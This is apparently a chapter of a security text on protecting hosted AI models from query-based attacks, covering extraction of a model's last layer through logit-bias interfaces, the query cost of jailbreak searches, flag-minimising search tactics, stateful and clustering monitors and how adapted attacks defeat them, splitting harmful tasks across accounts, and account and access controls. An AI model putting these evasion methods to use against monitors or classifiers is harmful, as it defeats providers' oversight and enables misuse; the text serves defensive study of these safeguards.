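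The last layer multiplies a list of activations by a matrix to produce a score for each token in the model's vocabulary. If there are 2,048 activations and 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. An attacker who collects the full lists of scores for more than 2,048 prompts will find that every further list is a combination of earlier ones. This reveals the number of activations, known as the model's width. The same lists also reveal the matrix, except for a linear transformation that the attacker can't determine.

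OpenAI's interface didn't return full lists. It returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities) for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, to make the model use them more or less often. Together, these two features gave away the rest. A large bias B lifts a token into the top five, where the attacker can compare it with a reference token:

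score of token − score of reference = log-probability of token − log-probability of reference − B.

Each query reveals four scores in this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 queries for each prompt. Carlini and colleagues also found ways to get more from each query. They extracted the whole matrix from two small models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They found the width of a version of GPT-3.5 for $200 and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost about $2,000, but didn't do it. OpenAI, which had given permission for the tests, confirmed the widths.

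After Carlini and colleagues reported the leak, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One measure the researchers had suggested was to reject queries that both use a bias and ask for log-probabilities. An attacker could still work out the scores by changing the biases and watching which token comes first, but the attack would cost about ten times as much, which would raise the estimate for GPT-3.5 to around $20,000. Removing the bias feature would stop every version of the attack the researchers developed.

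The restriction could help more here than it does for image classifiers, because copying a layer takes precise scores for thousands of tokens, while fooling a classifier takes only a rough estimate of the gradient. The direct harm was also limited, since Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the layers before it.

Interfaces that return only some token scores still reveal more than the answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest token scores are enough to predict, better than chance, details of the input that the user didn't ask about.

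### Price and penalties

Extra queries deter an attacker only if they cost something, and the price per query is usually low. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues gave the example of a commercial detector of sexual images that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries, or $2,400 for a million. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs from $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. The higher figure is for two models on which FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak.

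*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that an automated attack defeated two leading classifiers by seeing only whether each query was blocked. It took about 660,000 queries and $330 to defeat one, and about 800,000 queries and $210 to defeat the other. The first attack cost about a twentieth of a cent per query. The provider would have to charge 50 cents per query to raise the total to $330,000, and few ordinary customers would pay that. These figures exclude the months of skilled work that went into the attack, which for now may deter more people than the price does.

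The number of queries would be a greater obstacle if some of them had consequences. AISI ran its attack from accounts that were exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should therefore count flagged queries separately:

cost of attack = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag).

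They estimated the two costs from the rules of social media platforms. Facebook let users put 1,000 photographs in an album, but stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. On this basis, a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

Attacks designed to minimise total queries still raise many flags. The attacker starts with an image that the classifier would flag and tries to get it accepted, so every query on the wrong side of the decision boundary raises a flag. In the decision-only attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues examined, between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged.

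They then redesigned the attacks to raise fewer flags. Suppose the boundary lies at one of 1,000 possible distances. A binary search finds it in about ten queries, about five of which raise a flag. An attacker who starts on the accepted side and advances one step at a time needs up to 1,000 queries but raises only one flag. A compromise is to advance 32 steps at a time until the first flag, then go back and search the last interval in single steps. This takes at most about 63 queries and raises at most two flags.

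These changes reduced the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The redesigned *RayS* raised less than half as many flags as the original but made two to three times as many queries in total. Attacks that measured the size of a change by its total over all pixels were harder to improve and needed at least 350 times as many queries in total.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried *RayS* on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack raised 172 flags before it reached a typical change of 32 brightness steps out of 255, which was noticeable but left the content recognisable. The redesigned attack raised 79. If a platform restricted each account after seven flags, the redesign would reduce the number of accounts an attacker needs from about 25 to 12.

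Penalties for flagged queries are therefore a stronger barrier than price, even against an attacker who tries to avoid them. The effect grows with the length of the attack. If 1% of 660,000 queries raised flags and the provider closed each account after seven flags, the attacker would need more than 900 accounts. The easier it is to open new accounts, the smaller this obstacle becomes.

### What honest users lose

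Confidence scores help people decide when to rely on a model. A doctor who uses a classifier to examine scans would want to know whether its confidence is 51% or 99%, but a provider that returns only the label withholds this from the doctor as well as from attackers. Adding enough noise to the scores to prevent an attack can also make the model less useful.

The bias feature that leaked OpenAI's last layer also had legitimate uses, such as making a model keep to a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve only some of these uses. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which describes the same kind of leak, finds that the more effective protections either obstruct permitted uses or are expensive to build. It argues that providers need not change their interfaces, because the leak lets customers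 detect unannounced changes to a model, and such benefits outweigh the harm to providers.

A cap on queries affects heavy users most. A company that sorts a million photographs can't work with 1,000 queries a day, but an attack that takes 180 queries fits within that limit. Many people would need more than 180 queries to sort their holiday photos. Providers can set higher limits for trusted customers, but they then need a way to decide which customers to trust.

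Penalties for flags are easier on most users. Anthropic's system with a probe flagged 0.05% of traffic, so someone who sends 600 harmless prompts a month would expect 0.3 flags, well below the seven in the example. But some users would get more false alarms than others. Google DeepMind's selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, and at that rate a security professional would get seven flags after about 100 questions.

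## Can a provider recognise an attack from the pattern of queries?

An attacker who estimates a gradient or searches for a decision boundary sends many nearly identical queries, which few honest users of an image classifier do. A provider that stores earlier queries can check for this pattern, even if no single query looks suspicious. In principle, this is more selective than a cap on the number of queries, which restricts heavy users as well as attackers.

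The detectors in the earlier sections are stateless, meaning that they judge each input or conversation by itself. A stateful detector also uses a record of what came before. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, define it by two functions. If x(t) is the query at step t and S(t − 1) is the state stored so far, the verdict is

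C(x(t), S(t − 1)), where 1 means reject and 0 means allow,

and the detector then updates its state:

S(t) = U(S(t − 1), x(t)).

The state starts empty, and the designer chooses what it will contain. In the simplest version, the state is a list of past queries. U adds each new query to the list, and C rejects any query too close to one already on it. The main choices are how to measure closeness and whose queries go on the same list.

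### One history per account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples, with a separate history for each account. A raw comparison of pixels would be easy to evade, because a slight rotation changes nearly every pixel. They therefore trained a small network to turn each image into 256 numbers that change little when someone rotates, crops or brightens it. For each new query, the detector calculates

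score = average distance to the 50 most similar queries in the account's history,

and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if someone sent them in random order. After an alarm, the provider closes the account and clears its history. The attacker can carry on from a new account, so the number of alarms before an attack succeeds is also the number of accounts it uses up.

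Two unmodified attacks always succeeded eventually, but they used up many accounts. The label-only attack that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2018 took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 alarms. The boundary attack, which works along the decision boundary towards the original image, took 14,720 queries and triggered 288 alarms. Both attacks triggered about one alarm for every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison.

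Chen and colleagues then adapted the attacks by transforming each image to make the queries look less alike. The best version succeeded 76% of the time and raised 97 alarms on average. They also considered an attacker with only one account who avoids every alarm by waiting for old queries to expire. If the provider kept queries for 100 hours, this attack would take about 97 × 100 = 9,700 hours, or more than a year.

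This detector can miss newer attacks that need fewer queries. The label-only attacks by Liu and colleagues took a median of 39 queries, so more than half would finish before the detector could raise its first alarm. The designer could compare each query with fewer neighbours, but would then need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which would let attackers keep their queries closer together without being detected.

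### A store shared by all accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent queries from every account. Calculating the distance to millions of stored images would be too slow, so Blacklight computes a fingerprint for each image and looks it up in a table.

Blacklight first rounds the pixel values into bins 50 brightness steps wide, which removes most small changes. It then puts the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet). The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image give 3,053 overlapping runs. Blacklight combines each run with a secret random value and converts it into a hash, a random-looking code from which nobody can feasibly recover the pixels. It keeps 50 of these hashes, chosen by numerical order, and flags the image if more than 25 of them match the hashes of any one stored image.

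If one pixel value moves into another bin, at most 20 of the 3,053 runs change, so on average about 0.3 of the 50 hashes differ. Unrelated photographs have almost no hashes in common. Without the secret value, an attacker can't calculate an image's fingerprint before sending it.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within seven queries, and flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless images. They also compared it with the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10, assuming that the attacker switches accounts after an alarm and the provider rejects flagged queries.

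| Attack | Queries flagged, 2019 detector | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded, 2019 detector | Attacks that succeeded, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO (uses scores, estimates no gradient) | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
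| HopSkipJump (a faster boundary attack) | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The low percentages for the 2019 detector follow from its design. It flags at most one query in 51, or 2%, and the attacker receives useful answers to all the others. It protects a provider only to the extent that new accounts are expensive. With a store shared across accounts, opening a new account doesn't help the attacker, because its first query already resembles those sent from the old one. The provider can also reject each flagged query without banning anyone, so an honest user loses only one answer to a false alarm.

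Blacklight clears its store regularly, for example once a day, so a patient attacker can wait and then continue. Li and colleagues estimated that the fastest of their attacks would take 1,092 days if the attacker stopped after each rejection and waited for the next reset. That is roughly one useful query a day, so an attack that needs only 39 queries might take less than six weeks. Attacks that use few queries are also harder to detect. When Li and colleagues kept only ten queries from each recorded attack, Blacklight caught between 31% and 100% of them, depending on the type of attack.

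### The trade-off with false alarms

Honest users sometimes send similar images. Two people who upload the same popular picture on the same day produce identical fingerprints, and Blacklight would reject the second upload. A shared store makes such matches more likely. If any two images from honest users have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a query compared with 100 stored images would raise a false alarm about 0.01% of the time, but a query compared with a million would do so about 63% of the time.

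*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well a detector can perform at a given false positive rate. A false positive here is a match between two images that are not part of an attack. The proof assumes that the attacker adds random changes drawn from a normal distribution, that the detector uses a fixed threshold T, and that its encoder multiplies the distance between two images by at least *a* and at most *b*.

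The detector catches a changed image only if its encoding is within T of the original's, so the change can't be larger than T/a. It also flags any two honest images within T/b of each other. If honest images are M apart on average, the share of pairs further apart than T/b can be at most M × b/T, because otherwise the average would exceed M. A provider that wants a false positive rate of f therefore can't set T above M × b/(1 − f). Together, these steps give

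detection rate ≤ probability that the change is no larger than (b/a) × M/(1 − f).

In a simple example, each image is a single number, M = 1, and the encoder leaves distances unchanged (a = b = 1). If the attacker's changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 96% of them. With a standard deviation of 2, it can catch at most 39%, and raising this limit to 68% would require a false positive rate of 50%.

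The limit only constrains a detector when the attacker's changes are about as large as the typical difference between honest images, and most attacks on image classifiers use much smaller changes. It also doesn't strictly apply to Blacklight, whose hashes change abruptly when a pixel value crosses into another bin. Hooda and colleagues therefore tested Blacklight's fingerprints and those of a similar detector on up to a million images. Higher detection rates always came with more false positives, and larger changes by the attacker made the trade-off worse.

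### Watching how the confidence moves

The designers of both image detectors tried to evade their own systems, and Blacklight still detected every transformed attack that reached its goal. But in 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that attackers who adapted to such detectors could defeat them. A provider can respond by lowering the similarity needed to trigger an alarm, but this raises the false positive rate.

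*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) adds a second test to remove these false alarms. Its starting example is a security camera, which produces long runs of nearly identical pictures. The classifier's confidence may vary from one picture to the next, but it should show no trend. In an attack, each query depends on the results of earlier ones, so the confidence tends to drift. A provider can measure this drift even if it hides the confidence scores from its customers.

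The first stage groups similar queries, using a looser standard of similarity than Blacklight's and some added randomness. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the second stage tracks the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the first image across the group. The detector flags the group only if a standard statistical test shows that successive confidence values are correlated.

Lee and colleagues mixed queries from five attacks with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives average results.

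| Detector | Attack queries caught, CIFAR-10 | Harmless images flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries caught, ImageNet | Harmless images flagged, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight's false positive rate was much higher than the 0.1% its designers reported because camera stills, which made up 29% of the harmless images, caused most of the false alarms. A service that receives few such stills would have far fewer false alarms. Tuning Blacklight removed the false alarms, but it then missed many more attack queries.

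The two-stage detector needs more queries than Blacklight to identify an attack, about 20 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. It could therefore miss the recent attacks that need the fewest queries. Lee and colleagues also ran the 2023 adaptive attack against their first stage, and it never succeeded within 50,000 queries. However, that attack was designed for earlier detectors, and they did not test one aimed at the second stage.

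### Similar requests to a language model

Thousands of people ask a language model for help with the same homework problem or the same kind of job application, so similar requests alone are not a sign of an attack. The detector also has to judge whether the requests are harmful as a group. Similarity is harder to measure too, because an attacker can make the same request in completely different words. Detectors usually compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

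In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues tested whether such a detector can stop automated searches for a jailbreak. They adapted a design from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). One language model judges each query by itself, as a stateless classifier would. The system also adds the query to the most similar cluster of earlier queries, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. When a cluster reaches five different queries, a second language model reads them together and decides whether they amount to an attack. If it decides they do, the system rejects every later query that falls into the cluster.

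If a cluster passes this review, the second model reviews it again each time it roughly doubles in size, at 11 queries, 23, 47 and so on. A harmless cluster of 1,000 queries therefore gets only eight reviews, which limits the reviewing needed on popular subjects.

The tests used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and two attacks whose only feedback was whether the system blocked each query. The automated attack from February 2026 had a success rate of 77% against the first model alone and 0% against the full detector. In the other attack, a language model rewrites its prompt after each refusal, and its success rate fell from 80% to 9%. Both attacks send many variations of one request, so their queries fell into a few clusters, which the system soon blocked. After that, every response was a refusal and gave no information to guide the search.

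Zero successes in 35 requests is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. Sabolić and colleagues also chose mostly requests that take a long search to jailbreak, which helps a detector that needs several queries. But the February attack also failed on all ten easier requests they tried.

Attackers who adapted to the detector reached success rates of up to 100%, and one adapted attack also succeeded 94% of the time against a second clustering design. The detector therefore stops people who run a published attack unchanged, but cannot be relied on to stop anyone who studies it. A commercial version might be harder to beat, because Sabolić and colleagues used general-purpose models with written instructions instead of classifiers trained for the task. Only one of the 35 requests concerned chemical or biological weapons or drugs, so the results are weak evidence about the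 misuse that providers guard against most heavily.

### When a blocked topic shuts out honest users

Blocking a cluster of queries effectively blocks a topic, because the system refuses anyone whose request falls into that cluster. To measure this effect, Sabolić and colleagues drew harmless traffic from a pool of 560,144 real prompts. The stateful detector blocked 3.5% of the harmless queries, ten times the stateless classifier's 0.35%.

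An attacker can also cause such refusals deliberately, by getting the system to block clusters that contain ordinary requests. Sabolić and colleagues raised the false positive rate by 5.2 percentage points with 250 queries, 0.1% of all traffic. In traffic of 250,000 requests, that is roughly 13,000 more refusals, or 52 for each query the attacker sent. Someone who failed to find a jailbreak could still make the detector refuse so many ordinary requests that the provider switches it off. The damage would probably be smaller if blocks expired, or if the system checked requests in a suspicious cluster more closely instead of refusing them all.

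The detector in this study used only a stream of queries, without account data. The study therefore doesn't show whether adapted attacks would still work against a provider that also links queries by account, payment details or timing. It also doesn't show how many honest users would avoid restrictions if a provider restricted only the accounts that contributed to a harmful cluster.

### Harmful requests split into harmless parts

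An attacker who splits a task into parts may never send anything that a provider would want to refuse, whereas a search for a jailbreak contains the harmful request. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used its coding agent against thirty targets. Separate software divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic uncovered the operation by combining evidence from different sessions.

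Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much such splitting helps an attacker. They wrote difficult multiple-choice questions about biological misuse and kept 50 that weak models usually got wrong and well-guarded models refused. GPT-5 answered 1% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split the questions and combined GPT-5's answers to the parts, it got 45% to 51% right, depending on the version of the attack. Guessing accounts for some of these correct answers, but the weak model on its own did little better than guessing.

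Brown and colleagues also looked at the activations of another language model, Llama-3-8B. Jailbreaks produced activations close to those for refused questions, while the split questions mostly produced activations close to those for harmless ones. A probe applied to one prompt at a time would therefore have little to detect. Brown and colleagues proposed keeping a buffer of each user's past queries and judging them together, which works as long as the attacker uses a single account.

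The clustering monitor that Sabolić and colleagues adapted was built to detect attackers who use several accounts. A standard monitor first gives each conversation a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then clusters conversations from all users and adds up the highest scores in each cluster. Three related conversations with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would each fall below a threshold of 0.8, but their total of 1.5 could be high enough for the system to have a language model read them together.

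Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on hacking exercises that a supervising model had split among several agents. A standard monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks, but nearly all of those split within a single conversation. The researchers then hid the attacks in harmless traffic and compared the two monitors at higher false positive rates.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
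|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. These gains are useful, but the test contained a very high proportion of attacks. If 272 harmful conversations are hidden among 27,200 harmless ones, the monitor refuses about 400 of the harmless ones. The example in the section on probes used a rate of only one attack in 100,000 exchanges. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and they conclude that it helps against distributed misuse but doesn't solve the problem. In two months of red-teaming, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt in different sessions.

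*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with traffic that has no user identifiers. It matches each request with earlier ones that seem to have the same purpose, and it outperformed three other defences in its designers' tests. One of those defences, a monitor that checks a window of recent requests, had a false positive rate above 10%.

The basic difficulty is that honest users may want the same parts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, calculated how well any detector can do if the provider can't tell which requests belong to the same person. They assume that nothing distinguishes an attacker's request for a part from an honest user's. If the attacker has one try at each part, the lowest achievable success rate is

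1 − B/D,

where B is the number of honest requests that the provider is prepared to block and D is the number that it would have to block to stop the attack for certain.

Suppose an attacker needs to request each of a task's three parts once, while honest users request them 10, 20 and 50 times respectively. The provider can stop the attack by refusing all requests for the rarest part, but this blocks 10 of the 80 honest requests. If the provider is willing to block only 1% of honest requests, or 0.8 of the 80, it can refuse requests for that part only 8% of the time, and the attack succeeds 92% of the time. If both honest users and the attacker try up to five times, the attack's success rate rises to 98%, because honest users who are refused ask again and are refused again, which uses up more of the 1% limit.

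A provider can distinguish attackers from honest users far better if honest users have established accounts that it recognises and the attacker uses new ones. It can then refuse certain requests from new accounts with little effect on established users. This advantage disappears if honest users also use new accounts, or if the attacker can keep retrying and learn which requests get through.

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor, on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same parts. They allowed a detector to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. This test was harsher than the one by Brown and colleagues, which used ordinary coding and web traffic as harmless examples and accepted more false alarms. A reference detector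 that knew who was combining the answers stopped every attack and blocked no honest request, so the other policies lacked information about people rather than about the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs a reliable way to link identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

### What the provider has to store

A stateful detector has to keep information about every user's queries. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that keeping images longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which was one reason they stored 256 numbers for each image instead. Blacklight keeps even less. The hashes for a million images take up about 2 gigabytes, they don't reveal the pixels, and the provider can delete them every day. Even so, a user whose image is rejected can infer that someone has probably submitted a nearly identical one recently.

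Detectors for language models need much more data, including the text of requests, because a model can't judge from hashes whether a group of requests is harmful. The version Sabolić and colleagues tested stores up to 256 queries per cluster and shows up to eight of them to the second model. Brown and colleagues' monitor reads conversations from different users side by side, and these may include medical questions or a company's source code. Keeping the text for longer would catch slower attacks but expose more private text if someone stole it. Linking requests to real identities would help with split requests, as Sun and colleagues note, but it would reduce users' privacy somewhat and make the service harder to access.

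## Does checking who may use a model keep attackers out?

Several of the defences described so far work only if attackers run out of accounts. Sun and colleagues concluded that a provider must either link identities reliably or impose a cost for creating new ones. Providers can try to do both by checking who their users are. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly from loosest to strictest.

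| Measure | Attacker it stops | Attacker who gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and bans | Someone with one account and no easy way to get another | Someone who can buy or create accounts in bulk |
| Identity verification | Someone who must stay anonymous or needs many accounts | Someone who borrows or steals a verified account |
| Regional limits | Someone who connects openly from an excluded country | Someone who buys access from a reseller elsewhere |
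| Approved-user programmes for risky abilities | A stranger, who gets only the version with full safeguards | An approved user who misuses the access |
| Release to selected organisations only | Everyone outside those organisations | An insider, or someone who gets in through a supplier |

All five reduce the number of people who can try to fool a model.

### Fake accounts and the campaigns to copy Claude

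The most detailed evidence on bans is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic describes three campaigns to copy the abilities of its Claude models and attributes the campaigns to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or some 670 per account. MiniMax made over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Moonshot had only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

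The campaigns used distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Its aim differs from that of an adversarial attack because the copier wants Claude to answer correctly. The copier also usually asks for nothing that a safeguard should refuse. In a typical prompt, the copier told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning.

The evidence on fake accounts still applies to adversarial attacks, because an attacker searching for a jailbreak also needs to make many queries and continue after bans. The automated search that took 660,000 queries would need about 1,000 accounts if each made 670 queries. Anthropic reports that a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

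Accounts used for jailbreaking would probably not last as long, since their prompts raise more flags. If the provider closes each account after seven flags, a network of 20,000 accounts can raise a total of 140,000. That is enough for the whole search if no more than 21% of queries raise a flag. Above that rate, the attacker would need replacement accounts.

Banning single accounts failed because they were easy to replace. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers went through commercial services that resell it. These services spread the traffic over many accounts, some with Anthropic and some on other companies' cloud platforms, and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Banning one account in a network of 20,000 removes 0.005% of the capacity until a new account replaces it.

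The pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of these accounts to specific researchers, and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts with the public profiles of senior staff.

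The stateful detectors in the previous section mostly lacked this kind of evidence. Such evidence seems to help a great deal, but it did not make detection fast. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but the campaign still reached 13 million exchanges. A jailbreak search could finish in a twentieth as many. The figures also cover only the campaigns that Anthropic found, and a more careful attacker could avoid shared payment methods.

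### Verifying identity and location

Identity checks make each new account harder to open. Since the campaigns, Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI requires applicants to its cybersecurity programme to show a government-issued ID and give details of their business. Someone who needs 1,000 accounts would have to find 1,000 people willing to be identified, or obtain as many convincing forgeries.

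An ID check shows who opened an account, but not who is using it now or what they intend to do. OpenAI therefore forbids customers from sharing their credentials, and has required hardware security keys for individual accounts in the programme since September 2026. These are physical devices needed to log in, so a stolen password alone isn't enough. On its application page, OpenAI says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

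Regional limits are easier to evade, as the resellers showed. A provider can see where a connection comes from, but a reseller's connection comes from wherever the reseller has its servers. Limits based on nationality are harder still to enforce. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

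The rule was meant to exclude foreign attackers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Most users waited until 1 July to get Fable 5 back. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to a preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, a public body responsible for defence, lost its access.

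The order was a response to a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The classifier dealt with the reported attack more directly than a limit on nationality, which would have left the jailbreak open to any American.

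### Restricted release and the Mythos incident

The strictest measure is to give a model only to organisations the developer has chosen. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. In testing, the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers and written working exploits for them. Anthropic gave access to 12 launch partners (counting itself) and about 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing, which was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

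Outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that members of a private channel on the chat service Discord had guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. By the time the story appeared, they had used the model regularly for two weeks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's environment and had no evidence that the access had gone further.

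The group was reportedly curious about unreleased models and did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. But it would not have needed an adversarial prompt to use the model's hacking abilities, because Anthropic had built the model for partners who needed them and relied on restricting access.

The size of the partner group made a leak likely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who estimated that thousands of people had access through the partner companies. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the probability of at least one leak is

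1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%.

In June, Anthropic gave another 150 organisations access to its Mythos model, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

A leak to a handful of people is still much less dangerous than a public release, and the restriction gave defenders time to act. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. The incident is evidence against relying on restricted release alone, especially where a contractor's security is weaker than the developer's.

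### The same model with and without safeguards

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in early June, it wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. On 9 June it judged its new safeguards strong enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so the safeguards that apply depend on who the user is.

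The classifiers on Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers passed requests to a weaker model in less than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

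An attacker who takes over an approved Mythos 5 account doesn't have to defeat the cybersecurity classifiers, though few people have access to the model. Anyone can try to jailbreak Fable 5, but each attempt has to get past the classifiers, which Anthropic can improve when an attempt succeeds.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer several levels of access between these extremes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) introduces three tiers for security professionals, who have fewer requests blocked on Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers above standard access. The table gives OpenAI's current terms.

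| Access | Who may apply | Newest general models (GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol) | Specialised cybersecurity models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Standard safeguards (fewer refusals on some older models) | None |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses only, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

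The tiers can differ greatly in how much hacking help they provide. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using requests for advanced help, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. An attacker who wants this kind of help would gain more from a Red account than from most jailbreaks.

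OpenAI also forbids customers with these accounts from reselling access or building it into products for others, which bans the business model behind the fake-account networks. Organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber need a verified security setup, and those that use it through the API must connect from internet addresses on an approved list. The list would stop someone using a stolen password or access key from home, but not necessarily someone working inside an approved company's systems, which is roughly how the Discord group got access to Mythos.

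### What a thief could do with the weights

All these measures depend on the model running only on computers the provider controls, so its parameters, also called weights, must stay secret. The Discord group could only send queries to Mythos, so Anthropic could still monitor the group and shut it out. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on private hardware, where the provider couldn't count queries or ban accounts.

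Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. According to UK AISI, they can't enforce monitoring, classifiers or bans on a downloaded copy, because these safeguards require control over access. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does affect the copy, but a user with the weights can often reverse this easily. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, adds that a release is permanent, because people can keep and redistribute their copies. The same would be true of stolen weights once a thief had passed them on.

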